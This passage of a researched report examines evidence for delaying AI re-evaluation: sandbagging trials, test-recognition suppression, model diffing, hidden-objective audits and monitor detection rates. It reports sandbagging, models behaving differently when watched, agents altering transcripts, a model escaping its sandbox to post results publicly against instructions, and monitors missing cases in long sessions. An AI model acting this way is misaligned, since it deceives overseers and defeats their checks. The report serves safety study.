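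In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models. It got two of the five right, still worse than guessing. But one correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore both sandbagging models to full performance on that task, although the team ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges and learned the result only afterwards. The same training sometimes raised benign models' scores too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

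Training the model on a correct example may be enough for a capability re-evaluation. A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs to measure its full performance, and often doesn't need to know why the first score was low. The training takes few resources, and in this trial it was more dependable than any probe.

Taylor and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from either result. Models that rely on a password may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform without being trained to. But the red team could train the behaviour in directly, which may make it harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. With ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team, the trial was too small to estimate a detection rate.

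Its rules barred the red team from training its models against the probes, because earlier research had shown that such training can hide behaviour from them. A developer could cause the same problem by accident if it uses a probe's alarms to correct a model during training, so it should keep at least one probe out of training and use it only for assessments.

### Suppressing test recognition

A probe can show that a model has recognised a test. To find out whether this matters, testers can weaken the recognition and measure the behaviour again:

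1. Write pairs of prompts that are alike except that one looks like a test and the other like real use.
2. Subtract the average activation on the realistic prompts from the average on the test-like ones. The result, v, is a direction associated with recognising a test.
3. Repeat the behavioural tests while subtracting some of that direction from the model's activations, so that h becomes h − αv. The number α sets the strength.
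4. Check that signs of test recognition have fallen, using a separate probe as well as the model's written reasoning, and that the model can still do ordinary tasks.
5. Repeat with a random direction of the same size. If that changes the behaviour as much, the disturbance itself is probably responsible.

This is the only one of these methods that directly addresses whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test. If the rate of misbehaviour stays the same after recognition has clearly fallen, the earlier results deserve more trust. If the rate rises, the earlier results understated it, and the developer should report the higher figure.

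When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which made its good scores hard to interpret. When researchers suppressed the internal directions associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour increased in some tests but remained comparable to or lower than that of earlier Claude models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named this as one of the cases that influenced his team's choice of research.

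The mixed finding was useful because it showed Anthropic that the original scores could not be trusted as they stood, and roughly how far off they were. A similar pair of figures for Mythos 5.2 would answer most of cheema's complaint and help explain why newer Claude models attacked so rarely in AISI's simulated hacking challenges.

The method can fail without evaluators noticing, because a model may represent a test in several ways, and suppressing one can leave the others in place. The direction v may also include some general wariness, since prompts that look like tests tend to be contrived or suspicious. Removing wariness might make a model more reckless even if it had never behaved differently for testers. Trying several sets of prompt pairs helps, since they are unlikely to all have the same flaw, but nobody can be sure that the model has completely stopped recognising tests.

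### Comparing two versions from the inside

A developer with the weights of both the old and the new version can also look for changes without deciding in advance which concept to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a simple way to do it:

1. Give both versions the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. At a middle layer, subtract the old version's activation from the new one's for each of the first five tokens, and average the differences over all the samples.
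3. Insert the average difference into a special prompt that makes the model produce related words.
4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the new version's activations while it answers unrelated questions, and see which subjects come up.

One of the models had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. When the researchers added the difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began recommending high-growth stocks. The related words from the third step included "stocks", "investments" and "high".

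The researchers tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it did more than twice as well at identifying the general aim and more than 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

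Comparing a fine-tuned model's internals with the base model's could suggest the subject of a customer's fine-tuning data. The base model's developer could then write test prompts that resemble the data without seeing it. The method has at least been tried on relevant cases, since six of the 33 models had learned broad misbehaviour from narrow data such as bad medical advice.

This method is much weaker as evidence that nothing relevant has changed. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared. They suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share one theme. A developer's regular update uses far more varied data, so it might change the model's behaviour substantially but leave little trace. The researchers also warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for models with broader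 training.

Crosscoders may suit broader changes better. They learn a shared set of internal features for two models and identify those found in only one. Researchers have used them to study what chat training adds to a model, though they first had to correct some problems with the method.

Either kind of comparison requires the old weights, which is another reason to save them at each full assessment. In the investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, METR could not query the main model involved, and according to OpenAI, neither could its own researchers. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that the roughly 140 pages of published accounts don't mention anyone examining the model's internal activity.

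### Translating internal activity into text

Probes and comparisons produce scores and lists of words, which take some skill to interpret. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that produces sentences instead. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a written description, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

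Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model had internally represented the situation as a test without mentioning it. A reader of the transcripts would have missed these cases. For re-evaluation, a tester could run the same tasks on the old and new versions and compare how often the tool's descriptions mention tests, concealment or harm. This comparison would support a broader claim of no relevant change than a set of probes could, because nobody has to list the concepts beforehand.

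The descriptions can be wrong, however, because the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward truth or readability. A description could contain an invented detail that doesn't harm the reconstruction, or wording that the second copy can use but that misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They checked their findings on Opus 4.6 with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed as the description implied. A tester should do the same before acting on a surprising description, and shouldn't treat the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong.

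### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers test whole audits, rather than single tools, by hiding something in a model and asking people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

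This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights and relied heavily on searching the data to find the answer. An outside tester usually has neither the data nor the weights, and even a developer may not know which of billions of documents to search.

Later work has tried to automate the audit. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic built an AI agent that found the same objective in 13% of its investigations, rising to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents given the team's text descriptions are better than agents with other tools at finding what is wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and that they can succeed without the model's training data. Success without that data removes one of the main doubts about the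 2025 result, at least for models with a planted fault.

Anthropic has since made audits of this kind routine. The scores for test recognition in the Mythos 5.2 system card come from readings of the model's internals for every transcript in the audit. Because the company scored four models in the same way, readers can see a trend across versions, which a single audit wouldn't show. But an AI model turns the readings into scores, and its errors could be similar for all four models.

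All of these audits looked for something that a person had put in the model. Unusually, AISI's trial also included models with nothing to find, and the blue team flagged every one of these. A method that finds hidden objectives in three cases out of four is much less useful if it also reports them in models that have none, since a developer can't hold back every release that looks suspicious.

### What a clean result is worth

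One reason to use internal evidence is that outputs and written reasoning are becoming less reliable guides to what a model is doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has become more worried about relying on them, because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in text. AISI has measured a similar change in mathematics. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than AISI expected.

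Henry also argues that interpretability can provide evidence independent of behavioural tests. If a model behaves differently under observation, behavioural tests become unreliable, but a reading of its internal activity doesn't obviously become unreliable too. Agents can also tamper with written evidence. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale.

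Sceptics mostly accept that interpretability tools find real things, but doubt that it means much when the tools find nothing. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving narrower problems with measurable results. It says most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those of large models doing long tasks with tools. These behaviours also matter most when deciding whether to re-evaluate an agent.

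Success on planted faults may also overstate how well the methods work on real ones. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how oversight of AI is likely to change. In a personal comment on it, Jordan Taylor wrote that auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have built into a model, if the model is aware of the goal, but that this may be "easy-mode" compared with what is coming. Real faults may be vaguer than planted ones, and future models may be better at hiding them.

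The value of a clean internal audit depends heavily on its detection rate. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 model versions have a serious hidden fault, and that the audit catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 20% of the others. Of the versions that pass, 40 are faulty and 720 are sound, so a clean result lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 5%. Few people would wait an extra six months because of that improvement. To bring the chance down to 1%, the audit would have to catch about 93% of faulty versions.

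Nobody has shown a detection rate as high as 93%. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an audit that found ten out of ten planted faults could still miss about a quarter of such faults. To show a 93% rate, an audit would have to find around 40 planted faults in a row, and those faults would have to resemble the ones that arise in practice.

METR's reviewers reached a similar view of Anthropic's evidence as a whole. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk from Anthropic's models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was brief and relied entirely on that report, so they may have missed other evidence Anthropic had.

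The people building interpretability tools make similarly limited claims. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that Anthropic already ran monitors based on this approach on deployed models. He also said that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

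Internal checks are better grounds for testing sooner than for waiting longer. If misbehaviour rises when testers suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, or a comparison reveals a subject that nobody meant to train on, the developer has good reason to bring the next full assessment forward, and a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. A developer that wants to wait longer because its internal checks were clean should publish how many planted faults those checks found and missed, and how often they flagged a healthy model.

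## What monitoring can show, and how shifts in use matter

Monitoring has an advantage over evaluations because models seldom classify real use as a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in each set of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations.

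Monitoring also suits some risks that are hard to test for in advance. OpenAI, for example, thinks it is a better way to deal with influence operations than pre-release evaluations. But monitoring can only reveal failures in what people already do with a model, and only if the developer records them and a person or program checks the records.

### Where the evidence comes from

The delays in this table are rough estimates, because companies rarely publish them.

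| Source | What it covers | Likely delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | All recorded use, or a sample | Seconds if live, otherwise hours or days | Failures that nobody designed them to find |
| Privacy-preserving analysis | Large samples, reported as totals | Days or weeks | Single serious cases |
| Human review | A few dozen sessions a week | Days | Anything the automated filters didn't pass on |
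| User reports | Failures that users notice and mind | Hours to weeks | Convincing errors, and harmful help that the user wanted |
| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses) | Weaknesses that outsiders choose to look for | Weeks or months | How often a weakness matters in real use |
| Threat investigations | Accounts that already look suspicious | Days to months | Attackers who look like ordinary customers |
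| Outside researchers | Whatever the developer gives them access to | Months | Recent changes and private data |

Classifiers do most of the monitoring because people can read so little of what models produce. Anthropic's April 2026 risk update gives unusually detailed figures for how the company monitors its staff's use of Claude. One classifier, which read only the model's outputs, checked every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent scaffolds, but only 5% of those from other tool use. Another classifier also read the prompts and checked a quarter of the actions in the common scaffolds. It would have a 94% chance of checking at least one action in a session of ten, but only a 25% chance of checking any particular action.

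A further filter removed 95% of the second classifier's alarms, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. Filtering this heavily can hide real problems. Claude twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake, and the classifier flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was because the filter focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for hospitals, with frequent automated screening and less frequent human review, because staff can't manually check every measure for every model.

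Privacy-preserving analysis reports totals instead of individual conversations. Totals can reveal a slow change in what people use a model for, which no single conversation would show. Williams and colleagues, for example, automatically removed identifying information from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and published only rates. But their main sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so it gives little evidence about some of the uses in which a model can do the most damage.

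*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classed 53% of the public incidents it could verify as silent, meaning that they could pass the standard checks on errors, speed and availability. User reports can miss failures too, because they depend on people noticing that something is wrong. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on people's own devices and found that its confident errors looked just like its correct answers. And someone who gets forbidden help from a model has no reason to report it.

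Investigators and outside researchers see more of the detail, but often later. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), dated September, describes misuse from as early as December 2025, so some readers may have learned of a case nine months after it happened. In August, Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) described a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR studied how people use Claude. The European Commission's chapter asks companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

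Sometimes a developer learns of a problem from an outsider. Constantin reports that a tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to a few contractors who had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all of the delay was in detecting it.

### How a shift in use changes the failure rate

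A model's overall failure rate is an average over everything people do with it:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

- F is the overall failure rate.
- w is the share of use that each kind of task makes up.
- f is the failure rate on that kind of task.

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 2% of long agent tasks. If long agent tasks make up 1% of use, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2%, or 0.119%. If they grow to 20% of use, the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.48%. The model now fails about four times as often, although nobody has changed it. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a change in the mix of tasks.

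A developer can often correct for this without running new tests:

1. Sort the sessions from the last full assessment by kind of task, and work out the failure rate for each.
2. Use monitoring to estimate how much of current use each kind makes up.
3. Multiply each old failure rate by the new share, and add up the results.
4. Repeat the sum with the upper end of each failure rate's uncertainty range, and compare that total with the rate the developer considers acceptable.

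The last step matters because the old assessment may have included very few examples of a task that has since become common. If it covered 10,000 sessions in the original proportions, only about 100 were of the rare kind, with perhaps two failures. Two failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 7%, so the new overall rate could be anywhere from 0.13% to 1.5%. With 40 failures in 2,000 sessions of the rare kind, the range for the overall rate would narrow to between 0.37% and 0.62%. Rare but risky tasks are therefore worth giving a much larger share of the tests than their current share of use.

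Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate for each kind of task has stayed the same, which may not hold if the categories are too broad. For example, if "coding" meant short questions last year and day-long projects this year, the old failure rate would be misleading even if coding's share of use were up to date. Splitting the category by session length or by the tools involved would help.

#### Tasks with no old results

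If the old assessment didn't cover a task, it provides no failure rate to reweight for that task. Suppose 5% of use is a new task and the model fails on 0.1% of everything else. Without further evidence, the overall failure rate could be anything from just under 0.1%, if the model never fails at the new task, to about 5.1%, if it always does.

Only fresh tests can narrow that range. By the rule of three, 300 varied tests of the new task without a failure would put its failure rate below about 1%, so the new task would add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate. Fresh tests are also necessary when a familiar task comes with new tools or access, because the model can then fail in ways it previously couldn't.

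A change in use can expose a fault that a model already had. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to add bugs to code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The company's alignment audit missed the fault. Its staff didn't use the model in that way, so the fault would have done no harm until, for example, a new tool or scaffold changed how they worked. Anthropic's monitoring did detect the bad behaviour when it occurred. An audit of this model could have justified a long wait before re-evaluation only while the pattern of use stayed the same.

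#### How much rates move in practice

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across successive GPT-5 models. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, but the largest changes came with new models.

This is some of the best evidence that a failure rate measured at release can go out of date without a new model. It doesn't show that users were responsible, because OpenAI also edited system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods.

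A developer can tell the two explanations apart by keeping a sample of old conversations, where privacy rules allow it. If the failure rate has risen, the developer can have the current system answer the old conversations again and grade the answers the same way as before. If the failure rate on them matches the earlier one, the mix of use has probably changed. If it is higher, something in the system has changed, and reweighting won't fix the old results.

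### Tests built from real traffic

OpenAI also uses real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. The method that Williams and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds with a fixed set of instructions for an AI grader.
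4. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Because the prompts come from real users, models rarely recognise the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, about the same share as for real conversations.

Among misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, which are the cases in which a developer most needs a warning.

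The method's worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The method also produces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user and a model affect each other over many turns.

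Outside testers don't have recent private conversations, but older public ones are a partial substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions for three recent models were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average, but errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agent work. WildChat conversations are mostly short and involve few tools, so an outside tester shouldn't use them to judge whether an agent needs re-evaluation.

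### Agent work and long sessions

Agents are harder to simulate because what happens next depends on files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on the real systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with Codex.

The imitation was poor until they gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. An AI judge then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A score of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Reaching this standard takes much more information than most outside testers have.

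Even good tests can miss failures that only appear after hours of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour, but limited, monitored use inside the company revealed it.

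OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to retain instructions better, having found that retention got worse over long sessions. A new monitor checked the whole session, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even when each step seems fine. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It gave no detection rate, and models don't always repeat the same behaviour in a replay.

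### How much a monitor catches

Anthropic's April update does give detection rates. Anthropic tested two versions of the classifier that reads prompts and outputs, and the table gives the results for the one that reasons before answering:

| Test cases | What the classifier read | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthy attempts at a hidden task | Model's reasoning only | 96% |
| Invented reasoning about harmful, high-stakes actions | Model's reasoning only | 72% |
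| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | Prompts and outputs | 87% |
| Same cases after 200,000 tokens of harmless text | Prompts and outputs | 63% |
| Same cases with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | Prompts and outputs | 32% |

The fall from 87% to 32% is a reason for concern about long sessions, though Anthropic notes that the last row is less representative of its real setup, where the classifier runs many times during a session. The classifier caught 87% of Anthropic's own test cases whether the company added 200,000 or 400,000 harmless tokens beforehand. None of these rates would apply to a model that knew how to avoid the monitor.

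A shift in use can also make a monitor less reliable. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested tools for detecting psychological risks in chatbot conversations. In conversations with AI companions, an AI judge flagged many more claims of having a physical body than classifiers trained for the purpose did. Many of those claims were in role-play stage directions, which the classifiers' training data had left out. The judge may have found real cases that the classifiers missed, or it may have taken fiction literally. Researchers can check which flagged cases are real, but that doesn't tell them how many cases both tools missed.

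#### Planting known cases

The most direct way to measure detection is to put known failures into ordinary traffic and count how many come to light. Anthropic planted five transcripts in one day's traffic, and four got through its filters to researchers. A developer could do this regularly:

1. Prepare cases for each kind of serious failure. Include long sessions in which the failure comes in the middle, and some cases copied from real incidents.
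2. Insert them into every product that the monitoring is supposed to cover, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. Mark the cases in a separate record, so that nobody bans a real customer or counts a planted failure as a real one.
3. Record whether each case reached a person, at what stage it was lost if it didn't, and how long this took.
4. Repeat whenever the filters, the model or the pattern of use changes. Anthropic said it regularly updated its filters without measuring whether they still let the important cases through.

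As with audits of planted faults, a small trial gives only a rough estimate. Detecting four out of five cases is consistent with a true detection rate of about 28% to 99%. The developer can also test how it handles user reports by sending invented complaints through the support system and timing the response.

### What silence proves

Suppose that a monitor covers N sessions, that it detects a failure with probability d, and that it finds none. If the true failure rate is p, each session has a chance of pd of producing a detection. If the sessions are independent, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on pd at about 3/N, so the upper limit on the failure rate itself is about:

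p = 3 / (dN)

With a million sessions and a detection rate of 70%, the limit is about 4 failures per million. If the monitor reads only 5% of sessions, d is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%, and the limit rises to about 86 per million. For a failure that happens mainly in long sessions, d should be the detection rate for long sessions.

When the monitor does find failures, its count is too low for the same reason. If it detects 70% of failures, seven confirmed cases suggest about ten in total. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified, to estimate how many it missed, and treats its published counts as minimums.

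If d is zero, an absence of alarms is no evidence of safety. This was true of 133 million exchanges while Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, because the same setting also stopped flagged exchanges from being recorded for review. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it recovered some of the evidence by having Claude Sonnet 5 search them. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of those, 757 came from the company's own teams, and nearly all the others came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, according to Constantin.

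Researchers looking for unknown problems may need a stricter standard than the formula's. Williams and colleagues, searching for new kinds of misbehaviour, wanted 95% confidence that each kind would appear at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, even if there were ten kinds. They could therefore rule out only rates above about 0.003%, whereas the formula would give 0.0004% with perfect detection. They also assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared ten times. The main evidence for this is that it would have found calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

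#### Rare catastrophes and untried abilities

These limits are too high to be much use for assessing rare catastrophic acts. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. On a service with 100 million conversations a month, that rate means about ten failures a month, and even one might be unacceptable. If monitoring detects 70% of failures, ruling out a rate that high would take about 43 million conversations with no failures detected.

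The formula is also misleading if most sessions gave the model no opportunity to fail. If one session in 10,000 involves an attempt to break into a computer network, a million sessions contain only 100 attempts. With no detected successes, the upper limit on the success rate is then about 4%, not 4 in a million. If nobody has tried, N is zero and monitoring sets no limit. A capability evaluation can deliberately test such abilities, so clean monitoring results can't replace it.

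### Where monitoring doesn't reach

The developer can't see the sessions when people run a model from published or stolen weights. It can search code repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people are using the model, as the European Commission's chapter suggests, but it can't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Monitoring the developer's own service therefore doesn't justify delaying the re-evaluation of an open model. The developer's view is similarly limited for models that run on a phone or laptop if their conversations never pass through its servers.

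When another company hosts the model, that company may hold the only records. The developer's contract can require the host to run agreed classifiers and report the number of sessions, the number of alarms and how many planted cases the classifiers found. Without those figures, the developer should leave the hosted sessions out of N.

Some customers also choose services that keep no logs. They may use the model differently from other customers, so a developer can't assume the same failure rate for them. If they account for 10% of use, that 10% is like an untested task in the earlier calculation. Live classifiers can reduce this gap if they check each session and save only a count of alarms.

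Internal use can be the riskiest, because staff may have newer models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's April monitoring system covered most internal agent work but not reinforcement learning or most evaluations. After its models broke into real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally run only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

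In a letter, the office of US Rep. Casar pointed out that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

### Signals that call for a full assessment

Failure rates vary a lot in ordinary use, so a developer that ran a full assessment after every rise would be testing constantly. A modest rise in complaints justifies a light check. So does an unexplained change in the length of answers or in how closely they resemble earlier ones, both of which *Evaluation Blindness* recommends tracking. Stronger signals should trigger a full assessment:

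- Monitoring confirms a serious failure of a kind that the last full assessment didn't test.
- Someone shows that the model can do something dangerous that the last assessment concluded it could not do.
- The upper end of the reweighted failure rate is above the level that the developer accepted.
- Tasks with no old results exceed a share of use that the developer set in advance, such as 5%. For tasks in a dangerous field, the limit should be much lower.
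- Planted cases show that the monitor catches far fewer failures than the developer assumed when it set the interval.

If a monitor turns out to have been off, the developer should first search the stored transcripts with a working monitor. If the developer kept no transcripts, it has to remove those sessions from N and recalculate the limit, and should bring the full assessment forward if the interval depended on those sessions.

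## Combining evidence to justify a longer interval

A developer asking for a longer interval will usually offer several kinds of evidence, such as clean light checks, monitoring that raised no alarms and an internal audit that found nothing. Whether this combination justifies a longer delay than a clean light check alone depends mainly on whether the three methods would miss the same faults.

### Arguments with several legs

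Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Each leg has its own evidence and assumptions, and all the legs support the same claim. The safety case for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs, one based on how engineers built the software and the other on tests and analysis of the finished product.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much a second leg of an argument can add to confidence in a claim. They separated doubt about the evidence, which is weak if a developer has run too few tests, from doubt about the assumptions behind it, such as the assumption that the tests resemble real use.

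In their example, the assumptions behind a leg have a 10% chance of being unsound. If the assumptions are sound, there is still a 10% chance that the claim is false. If they are unsound, the calculation cautiously treats the claim as false. The total doubt is 0.9 × 10% + 10%, or 19%, so the leg gives 81% confidence. More tests of the same kind could never raise this above 90%, because they don't reduce the chance that the assumptions are unsound.

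A second leg with the same figures is useful if its assumptions hold when the first leg's don't. The benefit therefore depends on how often both sets of assumptions are wrong together:

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are wrong | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if they were independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they never fail together) | 90% |

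These figures are deliberately cautious because they include no added confidence for cases where both legs are sound. Bloomfield and Littlewood get 98.1% by pairing the testing leg with a mathematical proof that the software has no faults, again assuming independence. Such a proof leaves no doubt if its assumptions are right, but AI developers have no comparable proof for a whole model.

Independence between the legs of an argument is rarely plausible. If engineers discover that their tests didn't resemble real use, they have reason to think they misunderstood the system in other ways too, and should trust the other leg less. An AI developer in that position should also wonder whether the faults it planted to check its monitoring resembled real ones. Even researchers across a large and competitive field can make the same error. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study that found physicists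 around the world had been overconfident about their measurements of physical constants for more than a century.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled in more detail how testing and proof combine. In a reasonably plausible case, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third. But they also found cases in which a second leg that fully supported the claim left less confidence than the first leg alone.

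This can happen because both legs depend on the specification, the document that sets out what the software should do. The proof checks the software against the specification, and a mistake in the specification makes the expected test results more likely to be wrong. If an expert thinks software is more likely to pass the proof when the specification is wrong, a successful proof should make the expert more suspicious of the specification, and clean test results then count for less. AI evaluators can face a similar problem, because a model with a spotless record on behavioural tests may be well behaved or may have learned to recognise the tests. This is why METR could be more worried by a record cleaner than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

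### Three clean results

Suppose that a model version has a 5% chance of a disqualifying fault before anyone tests it. Light checks miss 40% of such faults, monitoring misses 40% and interpretability misses 50%. None of them ever raises a false alarm. If all the results are clean, the remaining chance of a fault is:

P = 0.05m / (0.05m + 0.95)

Here m is the share of faults that every method misses. If the misses are independent, m is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 8%, and the chance of a fault falls to about 0.4%.

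Now suppose that 30% of faults are invisible to all three methods, perhaps because the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of being watched. Each method's overall miss rate stays the same, so each must miss a smaller share of the other 70%. Light checks and monitoring each miss one in seven of those faults, and interpretability misses two in seven. The share of all faults that all three miss is 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7 × 1/7 × 2/7), or 30.4%, and the chance of a fault is about 1.6%.

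| Clean results so far | Chance of a fault if misses are independent | Chance of a fault if 30% are invisible to every method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Light checks | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Light checks and monitoring | 0.8% | 1.63% |
| Light checks, monitoring and interpretability | 0.4% | 1.58% |

When the methods share a blind spot, the interpretability work barely lowers the chance of a fault. That chance would stay above 1.5% however many more methods with the same blind spot were added. A developer that measured each method separately would find the same three miss rates in both columns, so it could not tell which column applied.

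A shared blind spot also shortens the interval that the combined evidence can justify. In the earlier example, faults arose at 2% a month and the developer accepted having an undetected fault 3% of the time, which allowed three months between tests. Suppose monitoring and internal checks both run continuously and promptly report any fault they detect. Monitoring alone would lengthen the interval to seven and a half months. Adding the internal checks would lengthen it to 15 months if the misses were independent, but only to about nine months with the shared blind spot. Even nine months is justified only if the full assessment at the end can find the faults that the other methods missed.

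To find out how much the misses overlap, the developer can run all the methods on the same set of planted faults. Out of 50 planted faults, about four should escape all three methods if the misses are independent, and about 15 if the methods share the blind spot. That difference is large enough to show up in one trial.

Real methods also raise false alarms. If each of the three independently flagged 10% of sound versions by mistake, about 27% of sound versions would set off at least one alarm. A developer might then be tempted to rerun a method until it raised no alarm, which would make that result almost worthless. An alarm should block the extension until somebody has found its cause.

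### What the methods have in common

Light checks, monitoring and internal audits look quite different, but they can share weaknesses.

The same family of AI models may grade the test answers, filter the monitoring alarms and interpret the deployed model's internal activity, so a kind of misbehaviour that this family doesn't recognise could pass all three checks. A more serious problem is that AI systems could manipulate the evidence. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers carefully analyse whether those systems could have done this.

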